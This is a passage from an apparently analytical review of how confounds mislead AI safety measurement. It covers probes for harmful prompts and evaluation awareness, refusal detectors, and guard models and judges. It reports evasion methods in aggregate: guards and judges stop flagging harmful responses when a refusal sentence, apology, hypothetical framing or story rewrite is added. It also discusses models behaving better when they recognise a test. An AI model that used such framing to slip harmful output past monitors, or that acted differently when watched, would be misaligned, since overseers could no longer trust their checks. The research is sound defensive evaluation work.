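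Two other experiments in the study avoid the regression, but both are weak. In the first, Sahoo and colleagues compared activations for the model's written reasoning with activations for short descriptions of the three reasoning types, which is a crude measure. The closest description matched the intended type for 42.5% of items. They call this near random, but with 750 items it would be about five standard errors above the 33.3% expected by chance.

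The second experiment added the difference between two types' average activations to the model while it worked on problems it had previously got wrong. This corrected 40.0% of them. Random directions of the same size corrected 31.7% on average, and 5 of the 20 did at least as well. The test used at most 15 problems, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

The study shows that 100% accuracy on this dataset is no evidence that the model represents reasoning types, since a probe that recognised only the benchmarks would score the same. But the regression adds no evidence that format is the whole explanation. The reasoning types do not overlap in format, so no adjustment can separate the effect of format from that of reasoning type.

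Separating them requires data in which each source contains several reasoning types and each type comes from several sources. Researchers could then regress out source and test whether the probe still distinguishes the types within each source. Even an imperfect mixture would help. With two types and two sources, if one type drew 90% of its items from the first source and the other type drew 90% from the second, ρ would be 0.8 and 36% of the gap would remain. Researchers could also train the probe on one set of benchmarks and test it on different benchmarks for the same types. Sahoo and colleagues suggest probing for subtypes within LogiQA and building benchmarks in which all three types share the same format and vocabulary.

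The same problem would affect a probe for harmful prompts trained on AdvBench and Alpaca. Regressing out the dataset would reduce any linear probe to chance, including one that detected harm perfectly.

### When the property makes the text longer

Like matching, regression can remove real evidence if the property being detected affects length. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of sycophancy in Gemini models, found a correlation of 0.178 between response length and the sycophancy scores that judge models gave to 1,200 responses. The judges may have given higher scores to longer responses because of their length, or the longer responses may have contained more flattery, since praise adds words. If longer responses did contain more flattery, subtracting the effect of length lowers the scores of the responses with the most praise. Adding the sycophancy label to the regression doesn't solve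 this, because among responses labelled sycophantic, those with more praise will still tend to be longer.

The study also shows why a single slope can correct scores badly: the correlation between length and score varied with the type of prompt. It was 0.548 for prompts that appealed to authority and 0.510 for prompts proposing something unethical. For prompts in which users sought praise for themselves, it was −0.163, because the most sycophantic responses were short and effusive. A slope fitted to all the responses together would probably correct too little in the first two categories. In the third, it would make the scores fall even more steeply with length. *The Granularity Gap* treats the reversal as evidence against a pure length bias in the judges and suggests a study that fixes response length in advance. Such a study would be more conclusive than a regression because the researchers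 would control length directly.

### What a linear correction leaves behind

Linear regression on length removes only the linear relationship, so a nonlinear detector can still use any nonlinear relationship that remains. For example, after a linear correction of averaged token scores, short and long texts can have the same mean score but different spreads, so a very high or very low score is still more likely to come from a short text.

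The correction can create a new cue. In *Confound-leakage*, Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) regressed the label out of ten standard datasets, the same operation that Sahoo and colleagues used to remove the source. Linear models lost accuracy, as the theorem in *LEACE* predicts, but decision trees improved on eight of the ten datasets and small neural networks on seven. On a dataset of bank customers, a decision tree's AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.98. When Hamdan and colleagues first shuffled the features to remove any information about the label, regression still raised the AUROC from 0.48 to 0.99.

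One cause is that many features take only a few distinct values. Suppose a feature is always 0 or 1, with a mean of 0.30 in one class and 0.34 in the other. Subtracting the class means turns the values into −0.30 and 0.70 in the first class, and −0.34 and 0.66 in the second. The class means are now equal, but each value occurs in only one class, so a decision tree can recover the label exactly. A nonlinear probe on residualised activations could face the same problem, because models often store activations with only two or three significant digits. If Sahoo and colleagues had trained a decision tree on their residuals, they might have found near-perfect accuracy instead of chance accuracy, and neither result would have been evidence about reasoning.

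Shuffling the features before the regression, as Hamdan and colleagues did, is a useful check because any accuracy above chance must then come from the correction. In one of their simulations, though, this check missed the leak, which appeared only when they shuffled the features separately within each value of the confound.

A simpler check is to measure whether the corrected score still varies with length. Pinto (2026) did this for a measure of refusal in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* and published the result as an erratum. The study adds a vector to a model's activations to change how often it refuses, and compares the strength needed in chat with the strength needed when the model works as an agent. Its main measure was called "length-controlled", but Pinto found that it was still correlated with length. The judge's correction worked in only one direction, which strengthened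 the correlation.

The error could have mattered, because a correction that acts differently in chat and agent responses can create a false shift like the one under study. Pinto therefore applied the correction identically in both settings and refitted the curves. The direction of the shift stayed the same in all five cases tested, and the published estimates did not change.

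## Refusal detectors, guard models and judges tested on edited responses

A regression on length estimates how a detector would have scored a shorter version of a text. Researchers who can edit the text can instead measure the change in score directly, by changing the form of a response, keeping the content that determines its label, and running the detector again.

### How an edit shows that a detector uses a feature

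The usual measure is the flip rate, the share of responses whose verdict changes after the edit. Each response is compared with its own edited version, so topic, source and most of the wording stay the same, and a changed verdict must come from the edit or from randomness in the detector. Matching and regression, by contrast, can only adjust for differences that researchers have measured.

Almost any edit can change a detector's verdict, so the flip rate needs a control. A good control edit changes the text in a similar way but leaves out the suspected feature. If adding a refusal flips 20% of verdicts and adding a neutral sentence flips 15%, most of the effect comes from adding any sentence, not from the refusal. Some studies instead score the unedited text several times, which measures the detector's randomness but not its sensitivity to added text.

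The design fails if the edit changes the correct label. Rewriting harmful instructions as a story may drop a step that made them usable, and a detector that then labels the story harmless could be right. Adding a sentence is safer than rewriting because it keeps all the original words, though it can still change the response's overall meaning. The best check is to have people label the edited texts without seeing the original labels.

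Flip rates also depend on how close the examples are to the detector's threshold. Suppose a guard model's scores for harmful responses follow a normal distribution, and an edit lowers every score by half a standard deviation. If the average score starts one standard deviation above the threshold, the share of harmful responses missed rises from 16% to 31%. If it starts three standard deviations above, the same edit raises the share only from 0.1% to 0.6%. A low flip rate on examples far from the threshold is therefore weak evidence that a detector ignores a feature. Even a high flip rate, which shows that the detector uses the feature, doesn't measure how much of its benchmark score came from it.

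### Refusal detection by stock phrases

Keyword rules respond to wording by design, so no such experiment is necessary. As the *SLDR* rule showed, they can misclassify answers as refusals and refusals as answers.

The phrase "it is not" is also on that rule's list and could occur in almost any explanation, so false alarms are hard to avoid with phrases this general. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) reports a hand check of 67 responses that a phrase filter had flagged. Of these, 63 were refusals, all from Llama 3.1. In the other four, the phrase appeared inside an answer of roughly 500 to 1,350 characters. Gemma 3 and Mistral had one flagged response each, both false alarms, so the filter's 94% precision may not carry over to other models.

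Missed refusals are harder to find, because checking flagged responses cannot reveal them. *Refusal Steering* (2025) describes Chinese models that avoid politically sensitive questions by changing the subject, omitting information or giving a state-aligned account. Some developers now deliberately train models not to use stock refusal phrases. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) trained models on safe answers that explain why a request is harmful. Only 0.21% of these answers opened with a conventional refusal phrase, compared with 93.9% before the researchers suppressed the generating model's tendency to refuse.

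Early research on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, added a further problem. Many studies counted a jailbreak as successful whenever the response contained no refusal. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, pointed out that a model can fail to refuse and still say nothing useful to an attacker. Their evaluator asks a language model whether the response refused, and how specific and convincing it was, each on a scale rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

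score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

The evaluator scores both refusals and incoherent answers 0. Souly and colleagues compared it with earlier evaluators on 1,361 responses, using the median rating of five human labellers as the ground truth.

| Evaluator | Average score minus human score | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | 0.484 | 0.580 |
| GPT-4 Judge | 0.208 | 0.262 |
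| OpenAI moderation | −0.161 | 0.197 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.013 | 0.090 |
| StrongREJECT prompt | 0.012 | 0.077 |

Based on the two figures, overestimates of harm account for about 92% of phrase matching's total error. Phrase matching also tended to rank jailbreaks in the opposite order to the human labellers, with a rank correlation of −0.394. Souly and colleagues explain this by showing that the jailbreaks best at preventing refusals also tended to make the model's answers worse. Much of the error therefore comes from using refusal to measure harm rather than from failing to recognise refusals. Phrase matching did much better on XSTest, where the task was only to recognise refusals.

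Evaluators now use several methods to detect refusals. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a framework for testing chatbots, lists keyword searches, trained refusal classifiers and general judges, and warns that a classifier trained on generic data may miss the way a particular application refuses. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o so that polite explanations and redirections would count as refusals. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) still uses phrase matching to count refusals of harmless requests, because the results are reproducible and earlier work found that they agree closely with human annotators.

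Trained classifiers also match human labels less often when people disagree about what counts as a refusal, and better wording rules cannot fix this. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, WildGuard agreed with people on 96.3% of the XSTest responses that annotators labelled unanimously, but it agreed with the majority label on only 89.5% of the full set. Annotators disagreed about whether the remaining responses were refusals because these responses asked for clarification, or stated a limitation and then gave partial help.

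### Refusal sentences and guard models

A guard model that labels responses as harmful or harmless should ignore a refusal if the response also contains harmful content. But it may learn from its training data to treat refusals as a sign of harmlessness, because developers often collect harmless responses from safety-trained models, which tend to refuse harmful prompts, and harmful responses from models without that training.

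Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, counted how often refusals are labeled harmless in two training sets. WildGuardMix, the training data for WildGuard, has 21,286 responses to harmful prompts, and all 10,651 refusals among them are labeled harmless. A guard that called every refusal harmless and everything else harmful would be right on 89% of the 21,286 responses. GR-Train, used to train the GuardReasoner models, has 19,750 refusals to harmful prompts, and only 114 are labeled harmful.

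To test whether guards had learned this rule, Feng and colleagues added a refusal sentence to harmful responses without changing anything else. They tried three refusal sentences and, as controls, three sentences that contained no refusal. The table gives results for nine guards on 282 harmful responses. A response counts as lost if the guard originally classified it as harmful and at least one of the three sentences changed the verdict to harmless.

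| Guard | Caught originally | Lost with a refusal | Lost with a control |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 67.38% | 37.72% | 0.71% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 74.11% | 21.71% | 4.98% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 75.53% | 15.96% | 5.67% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 64.18% | 18.09% | 4.61% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 62.41% | 6.38% | 4.26% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 76.60% | 8.87% | 4.96% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 81.21% | 6.03% | 3.90% |
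| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | 71.28% | 5.57% | 5.28% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 64.89% | 4.93% | 3.55% |

WildGuard stopped flagging 37.72% of all the harmful responses, more than half of those it had caught. One of the refusal sentences was enough to produce the whole loss. The control sentences changed only about two verdicts, so added text alone does not explain the loss. The controls matter more for several other guards. Qwen3Guard 8B stopped flagging 6.03% with a refusal and 3.90% with a control, a difference of only about six responses.

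Parts of the refusal sentences had smaller effects than the full sentences. When Feng and colleagues built up one sentence step by step, WildGuard's losses rose from 4.63% to 21.35%, while a fragment that expressed no refusal caused no losses. This suggests that the guard responds to the meaning of a refusal rather than to one particular word. WildGuard also labels whether a response is a refusal, and that label changed to refusal in only 61.6% of the cases where the harm label flipped. In the rest, the added sentence changed the harm label to harmless without changing the refusal label.

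The two Nemotron guards stayed close to their control rates. Their training data comes from Aegis2, which includes 5,200 synthetic safe responses that refuse directly, explain harms, offer other help or change the subject, so its safe responses take more forms than those in the other training sets. This fits the idea that the imbalance in those other sets caused the shortcut, but the guards also differ in their base models and training methods. Training the same model on both kinds of data would be a better test. The edits show only that WildGuard and the GuardReasoner models use refusal wording when classifying harm.

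### Repairing the shortcut and what it costs

Feng and colleagues then looked for the parts of each guard that produced the shortcut and switched them off. Their method puts a gate, either open or closed, on every attention head and on every neuron in the network's other main type of layer. It leaves the guard's weights alone and chooses the set of gates M that minimises

L = 10·L_correct(M) + L_shortcut(1 − M) + 10·L_sparse

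The first term requires the network with gates M to reproduce correct outputs. The second reverses every gate and requires the resulting network to reproduce the mistakes that refusal sentences had caused. The last term keeps the number of closed gates small. The researchers then permanently disabled the components behind the closed gates, which made up 0.7% to 8.6% of all components.

The repair was applied to seven guards, leaving out the two Nemotron models, which had little to repair. The average share of harmful responses lost fell from 16.39% to 3.44%, and WildGuard's fell from 37.72% to 2.85%. The repair also worked on responses outside the main test, reducing the average on a separate dataset, BeaverTails, from 17.00% to 4.00%.

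Average F1 on unedited responses fell by 0.30 points, with larger drops of 2.36 for GuardReasoner 1B and 2.93 for Qwen3Guard 0.6B. Five of the guards also label refusals, and the average share of real refusals they detected fell from 98.88% to 96.89%. WildGuard's share fell from 98.01% to 93.12%.

Most of the repaired guards caught more harmful responses than before, but their F1 barely changed, so they must also have raised more false alarms. The published recall and F1 figures imply that the average false positive rate rose from about 3.7% to 5.8%, and that Llama Guard 3 1B's roughly doubled, from 5.6% to 11.9%. The repair may therefore work partly by making the guards more likely to flag any response, which would also make their verdicts harder to flip.

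A low failure rate can also mislead. When Feng and colleagues disabled only neurons in WildGuard, the failure rate fell to zero, but the guard then caught just 30% of harmful responses. The failure rate means little without the number of responses originally caught, because a guard that catches few responses has few it can later miss.

### Apologies, length and style in safety judges

Judges often compare two answers instead of labelling one. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested 11 judge models on 2,303 pairs of answers to safety-related prompts. They added an apology, a false citation or a friendly offer of further help, or had a model rephrase the answer at greater length. They also swapped the order of the two answers.

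In one test, the judge compared an answer with an edited copy, and the correct verdict was a tie. The score is the percentage of comparisons the edited copy won minus the percentage it lost. In a more realistic test, the judge compared answers from two models, and the researchers measured how much one model's win rate changed when they edited all its answers. In the scores for order, a positive value means the judge favoured the answer shown first.

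| Change | Edited copy against original, median judge | Range over judges | Shift in win rate, range over judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | +48 | −49 to +97 | −8 to +15 |
| False citation | −7 | −48 to +2 | −8 to 0 |
| Greater length | −5 | −25 to +8 | −2 to 0 |
| Offer of further help | 0 | −17 to +10 | −1 to +2 |
| Order of the answers | 0 | −36 to +64 | −29 to +18 |

Apologies had the largest effect of any edit to the text. GPT-4 Turbo almost always chose the copy with the apology, while Command R tended to choose the one without. The score of 97 could reflect only a slight preference, because even a slight preference can decide every comparison when two answers are otherwise identical. GPT-4 Turbo's 15-point shift in the more realistic test is a better guide to the practical effect, and is still large enough to change which of two similar models looks safer.

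Extra length had little effect on the judges, who penalised it more often than they rewarded it. Earlier research found that judges favour longer answers, but longer answers often contain more information. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tried to keep the meaning fixed, so their result is better evidence about length itself. The result covers only comparisons of safety, and judges might still reward length when they rate helpfulness.

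A judge's agreement with human raters did not predict how well it resisted these edits. Larger models usually agreed with the raters more often than smaller ones, but were not consistently more robust. If most safe answers in a test set contain apologies, a judge that rewards apologies will agree with the human labels for the wrong reason. Combining three judges with different biases reduced the effects, but apologies and order still influenced the result.

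Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, had a language model rewrite 100 whole responses, half of them harmful, as bullet points, as news and as stories. Human annotators labelled the rewritten texts without seeing the original labels, and agreed with those labels on at least 99% of responses in every style. The table shows the share of harmful responses that each judge missed.

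| Judge | Original | Bullet points | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| WildGuard | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

When responses were rewritten as stories, the HarmBench classifier's false negative rate rose by 0.24, which means it missed 12 more of the 50 harmful responses. Eiras and colleagues had no dedicated control edit, but rewriting the responses as bullet points comes close to one, because the same model rewrote the same responses and the error rates hardly changed. Rewriting alone is therefore unlikely to explain the increase for stories.

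The sample is too small to show whether the rewriting affected WildGuard, whose rise comes from five responses. If the rewriting had no systematic effect, each changed verdict would be equally likely to go either way, and five changes would all go in the same direction about 6% of the time. The human labels were also yes-or-no, so a story could have become less useful to an attacker and still been labeled harmful.

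### Tests of newer judges

Zhou, Ye and colleagues (*Style Over Substance*, 2026) repeated the experiment in September 2026 with eight judges, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. They added fixed passages to 300 harmful responses and 300 refusals without changing the original text. For most judges, they also scored the unedited responses three times to measure how often the verdict changed by chance.

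The most effective passage was a refusal that then introduced the harmful text as hypothetical. It changed 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts from unsafe to safe, although that judge's verdict varied across repeated runs for only 0.5% of unedited responses. Taking a majority of three verdicts lowered the rate only to 18.2%. The same passage changed 8.3% of Llama Guard 4's verdicts, 0.4% of Claude's and 0.3% of gpt-oss-safeguard-20b's. A passage presenting the material as part of a university course changed more of Llama Guard 4's verdicts (12.3%).

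Because these passages could alter what a response claims, Zhou and colleagues separately analysed the ones that added only commentary, such as a disclaimer or an ethical reflection. Those changed 2.1% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's. Both rates exceed the judges' measured randomness, but the study had no neutral passage for comparison. In Feng and colleagues' study, neutral sentences alone changed up to 5.7% of verdicts, so effects of about 2% may have little to do with tone. The 19.9% is too large for neutral text to explain. Human annotators also checked 100 of the changed verdicts and confirmed 90 as errors by the judge. The other ten came from mistakes in the benchmark's labels.

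A different grading prompt reduced GPT-4o-mini's rate from 19.9% to 1.7%. The new prompt included instructions to ignore tone and framing and grade only actionable harmful content. The original already included instructions to judge content instead of tone and to count a refusal followed by harmful details as unsafe. The new prompt was also shorter and differed in other ways, so it is hard to tell which change helped, but the result shows that a judge's sensitivity to style depends partly on its prompt.

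These errors can distort comparisons between models. The added refusal changed 39% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts on responses from Vicuna-13B, but only 8% on responses from GPT-4. A model that often apologises before complying could therefore look safer than it is, and how much safer would depend on the rest of its writing. Zhou and colleagues used small or mid-sized general judges to save money, so their results may not apply to the strongest judges.

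One baseline that Zhou and colleagues test is a keyword rule that marks any response containing a refusal phrase as safe. Adding a refusal should change this rule's verdict on every harmful response, but they report a rate of 0%. The rule they ran probably differs from the one they describe.

RAND's *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) shows that such results are hard to interpret without enough examples. It tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick as judges on edited responses from several benchmarks. On HarmBench, their average accuracy was 76.67% on lengthened responses and 68.17% on exact copies of the unedited responses, so there is no sign that lengthening made the judges less accurate.

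Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes generally reduce judges' accuracy more than paraphrasing does. On HarmBench, accuracy was 50% to 62% after changes to spacing and indentation and 72% after paraphrasing. On FORTRESS, a benchmark of national security risks, accuracy was instead lower after paraphrasing (58%) than after layout changes (73% to 83%). Neither pattern is reliable, because the test used only ten original responses from each benchmark.

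In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested whether length had improved their own models' safety scores. The models' explanatory refusals averaged 71 words, compared with 17 for refusals from models trained on fixed phrases, so a judge biased towards long, careful answers might have favoured them. The researchers paired each AdvBench prompt with either a terse refusal or one padded with words that added no content. The judge gave both kinds of refusal the safest score, 1 on a scale from 1 to 5.

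Among 998 real refusals, longer ones tended to be scored as slightly more harmful (correlation 0.208). Zhang and colleagues note that they did not control length in these responses, so the correlation could reflect the content of the longer refusals. Still, it goes against the suspicion that length made refusals look safer.

The padded refusals are a better-controlled test, but the terse version already had the best possible score of 1, so padding could not improve it. The same was true of most of the real refusals, 96.3% of which also scored 1. The experiment therefore rules out a penalty for short refusals on this scale, but not a reward for length in less clear-cut cases. Testing for that would require padding borderline responses, whose scores could move in either direction.

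## Tests that vary content and form separately

Adding a refusal or a disclaimer to a harmful response changes its form but keeps its content. If the detector's verdict stays the same, it may depend on the content or on some unchanged part of the form. To tell which, researchers also have to change the content while keeping the form, and a crossed design includes both kinds of change.

### Filling all four cells

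Suppose the harmful prompts in a dataset tend to have one kind of phrasing and the harmless prompts another. Combining each type of content with each kind of phrasing gives four kinds of prompt, and the table shows how three hypothetical detectors would label them.

| Content | Phrasing typical of | Content detector | Form detector | Detector that needs both cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Harmful prompts | flags | flags | flags |
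| Harmful | Harmless prompts | flags | passes | passes |
| Harmless | Harmful prompts | passes | flags | passes |
| Harmless | Harmless prompts | passes | passes | passes |

An ordinary benchmark contains only the first and last rows, on which all three detectors are perfect. Adding harmless prompts with harmful phrasing exposes the form detector, but not the detector that needs both cues. That detector would miss any harmful request with innocent phrasing, so a full test needs all four rows.

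Two averages summarise the results. Let r be the share of prompts flagged in a cell, with a first subscript of 1 for harmful content and a second subscript of 1 for harmful phrasing:

content effect = ½[(r₁₁ − r₀₁) + (r₁₀ − r₀₀)]

form effect = ½[(r₁₁ − r₁₀) + (r₀₁ − r₀₀)]

A perfect content detector has a content effect of 1 and a form effect of 0, and a pure form detector has the reverse. For the detector that flags text only when both cues are present, each effect is ½.

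When a test set has equal numbers of texts for every combination of content and form, form no longer predicts the label, and every form appears with both labels, as matching requires. Filling every combination means writing the texts that the original data lacks. A language model usually does this, and its rewriting can introduce surface features of its own. A design can also vary one feature, such as layout, independently of the label while another, such as source, still predicts it.

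### Harmless prompts with the structure of harmful ones

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to probes for harmful prompts. They trained each probe on one harmful and one harmless dataset, using the final layer's activations at the last token. On held-out prompts from the same datasets, accuracy exceeded 98% for every model. Word-count classifiers scored between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%.

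GPT-4o then replaced the harmful words in the harmful prompts while keeping their grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The correct label for these cleaned prompts was "harmless", but the probes' accuracy on them fell to between 8% and 37%, which means they wrongly flagged 63% to 92% of them. GPT-4o also paraphrased the cleaned prompts, changing their structure but not their meaning. The table gives the false positive rates for probes trained with Alpaca as the harmless set.

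| Model | Harmful dataset | Cleaned prompts flagged | Flagged after paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | AdvBench | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | HarmBench | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 73.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 63.5% | 0.0% |

For Llama on AdvBench, replacing the harmful words lowered the flagged share by about 20 percentage points, and changing the phrasing lowered it by another 75, so the probe relied mostly on phrasing. Logistic regression and a small neural network were also only about 23% to 30% accurate on cleaned prompts, so the problem is not specific to the support vector machine that Wang and colleagues mainly used. Some of the apparent false alarms may be correct, because GPT-4o could have left some prompts harmful, but that is unlikely to explain rates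 this high.

The paraphrasing results cover only harmless prompts, so the crossed design is missing paraphrased harmful prompts. If the probes still caught harmful prompts after paraphrasing, they would be using content as well as structure. If the probes missed those prompts, the recovery in the table would only mean that they classify text as harmless when it has GPT-4o's phrasing.

Tests on unseen datasets suggest that the probes would miss many harmful prompts. Wang and colleagues trained probes on Alpaca and one of two harmful datasets, BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, then tested them on other collections. Accuracy was 79% to 95% on Dolly, a set of harmless instructions, but only 0% to 30.5% on the harmful prompts in HarmBench and 0.4% to 43.4% on those in AdvBench, so the probes missed most of the harmful prompts. One possible reason, which the study did not test, is that ForbiddenQuestions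 contains questions while Alpaca and AdvBench consist largely of instructions, so a probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions and Alpaca could have learned to treat questions as harmful.

The three models in the table did much better than the probes when prompted for a yes-or-no safety judgement. They classified between 96.5% and 100% of prompts correctly on Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. The probes' failure is therefore not evidence that the models cannot detect harm. But this test did not include the cleaned prompts, so the models may also rely partly on phrasing. Wang and colleagues published the study in July 2026.

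*Prompted to Discriminate* uses the models' own ability to classify by adding an instruction to classify the input and training the probe on the resulting activations. The probes transferred better between datasets, even when the instruction's labels were meaningless. Asking for a classification apparently makes the classes easier to separate, largely regardless of the criterion named.

Topic can mislead a probe as much as phrasing can. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) trained probes for five models on AdvBench and Alpaca, then tested them on 70 pairs of requests. The requests in each pair had the same topic and similar phrasing, but one was harmful and the other legitimate, such as a request to deploy malware and a request to analyse it. AUROC fell from at least 0.996 on AdvBench against Alpaca to between 0.701 and 0.860 on the pairs. At thresholds carried over from the original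 data, the probes caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also flagged 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones.

Within pairs, the harmful request still scored higher 83% to 93% of the time. The probes had therefore learned part of the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, but scores varied too much between topics for a single threshold to separate the two. When Schwarz trained probes on the matched pairs instead, they could make the distinction on all three models tested. The activations therefore contained the information, but the original probes could fit their training data largely without it.

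### Prompts that look like tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It matters for safety because a model that recognises a test might behave better than in ordinary use. Researchers have looked for it by training probes to separate benchmark questions from user prompts, but benchmark questions also have a distinctive layout, which the probes could be detecting instead.

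Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, compared test material and user prompts, each with and without a benchmark layout. The test questions came from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, and the user prompts came from ShareGPT. Devbunova used DeepSeek-V3 to rewrite suitable ShareGPT prompts as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. The test material without the benchmark layout consisted of opening lines from MuTual, a dialogue benchmark.

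Before adjustment, the benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters and the user prompts had a median of 113. Histogram matching removed most of this difference, leaving 1,076 examples of each. A standard probe was trained on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations for these two groups. A "paired" probe was trained on all four groups, so that layout no longer predicted the label. The table shows the share of each group that the probes classified as tests.

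| Prompts | Source | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions, benchmark layout | MMLU, ARC, GSM8K | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test material, free form | MuTual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User prompts, free form | ShareGPT | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User prompts, benchmark layout | ShareGPT, rewritten | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe had a form effect of 97 percentage points and a content effect of 2, while the paired probe had a form effect of 3 and a content effect of 96. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote user prompts in academic language without the benchmark structure, the standard probe classified almost none of them as tests, so a formal tone did not have the same effect as layout.

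An artifact of the rewriting nearly hid this result. DeepSeek-V3 sometimes filled in an answer field, which the benchmark questions lacked. With those answers included, the probe classified only 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests. Removing the answers raised the share to 94% or more.

Devbunova concludes that paired training taught the probe the difference between testing and ordinary use. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the standard probe fails, which is convincing. The design varies layout independently of context, but it doesn't separate context from the source of the prompts. Every deployment prompt in either layout came from ShareGPT, and no test prompt did. The paired probe's test set was a random fifth of the same data, so a probe that recognised ShareGPT's usual subjects would have done just as well.

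The perfect score on MuTual makes this explanation more likely. The first line of an everyday dialogue gives a model little reason to think it is being tested, but the line could easily be recognisable as coming from MuTual. The MuTual lines were also shorter than the user prompts, because Devbunova matched length only between the two groups that the standard probe trained on. DeepSeek-V3 had written only the reformatted user prompts, so its style could also have identified them as deployment.

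Neither probe classified any AdvBench or HarmBench prompt as a test, although both datasets are benchmarks. This is consistent with the probes having learned to recognise particular sources, but it doesn't rule out a more general signal, because a harmful request from a benchmark can look like one from an ordinary user. A better experiment would draw each context from several sources and hold some sources out of training.

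In June 2026, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues reused Devbunova's prompts in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, asking open models directly whether a text came from a test. On ordinary chat transcripts, the best of 37 models had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for human annotators in earlier work. On the crossed data, several of the better models fell to about chance. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct dropped from 0.676 to 0.508, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 0.644 to 0.491. Both recognised over 90% of the benchmark questions but almost none of the user prompts in benchmark layout.

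The highest AUROC on the crossed data was 0.622, from a model with only a billion parameters. This is weak evidence of awareness, since another model scored 0.329, which is even further from 0.5 but in the wrong direction. With 5,733 prompts, neither score is likely to be random noise, so the models were probably responding to features of the four groups that had little to do with testing. The labels may also be part of the problem, because a model that classifies a line of MuTual dialogue as not test-like is marked wrong for a reasonable answer. Llama scored near chance, while the paired probe scored almost perfectly on activations from the same model. This difference is easier to explain if the probe had learned to identify the prompts' sources.

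Nayan and colleagues argue that an internal signal persists when the format changes. They trained a probe on questions about whether a model was under its developer's oversight, then tested it on rewritten questions. The rewrites lowered Gemma-2-9B-Instruct's own accuracy from 0.575 to as little as 0.338, while the probe's AUROC stayed at 0.98 or above. But each rewrite behind these figures added the same fixed passage, such as an instruction to answer in a particular data format, to every question. This left the original differences between the two classes in place, so the probe could still use whatever surface features it had used before.

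The crossed data provide a harder test of the same claim. Probes for ten Gemma models, trained on other data, had AUROCs of 0.631 to 0.752 on the crossed data at each model's best layer, but their averages across layers were only 0.459 to 0.601. If the researchers chose the best layer by its score on the test data, the higher figures are too optimistic.

### The gap between harmful and harmless refusals

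A model's refusals can also act as a harm detector, and a crossed design can test what triggers them. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined attacks that put harmful requests into an unusual format to try to get past a model's safety training. Researchers usually report how often the model refuses these requests, but a high rate could mean either that the model recognises the harm or that it refuses anything in that format.

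In the September 2026 study, four models received 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench and 100 harmless requests on matching themes, each in ordinary text and in the unusual format. The harm gap is the difference between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests.

| Model | Harmful, ordinary text | Harmful, unusual format | Harmless, ordinary text | Harmless, unusual format | Gap, ordinary text | Gap, unusual format |
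|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.45 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

The AUROC of Llama's refusals as a detector of harm fell from 0.91 to 0.50, even though Llama refused a larger share of harmful requests. In the unusual format, the four models' refusal rates differed by at most 0.08 for harmful requests but by up to 0.69 for harmless ones. A benchmark containing only harmful requests would therefore rate all four models as about equally safe.

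The loss was statistically clear for every model except Mistral, and it depended on the format. In a second unusual format, Llama's gap was 0.18 and Qwen's was 0.77. Zhang and colleagues also placed the sentence that introduced the format before ordinary text. This sentence alone reduced Llama's gap from 0.83 to 0.16, mostly by making the model refuse harmless requests, but it hardly affected Qwen's. Most of the effect on Llama therefore came from the introductory sentence rather than the format.

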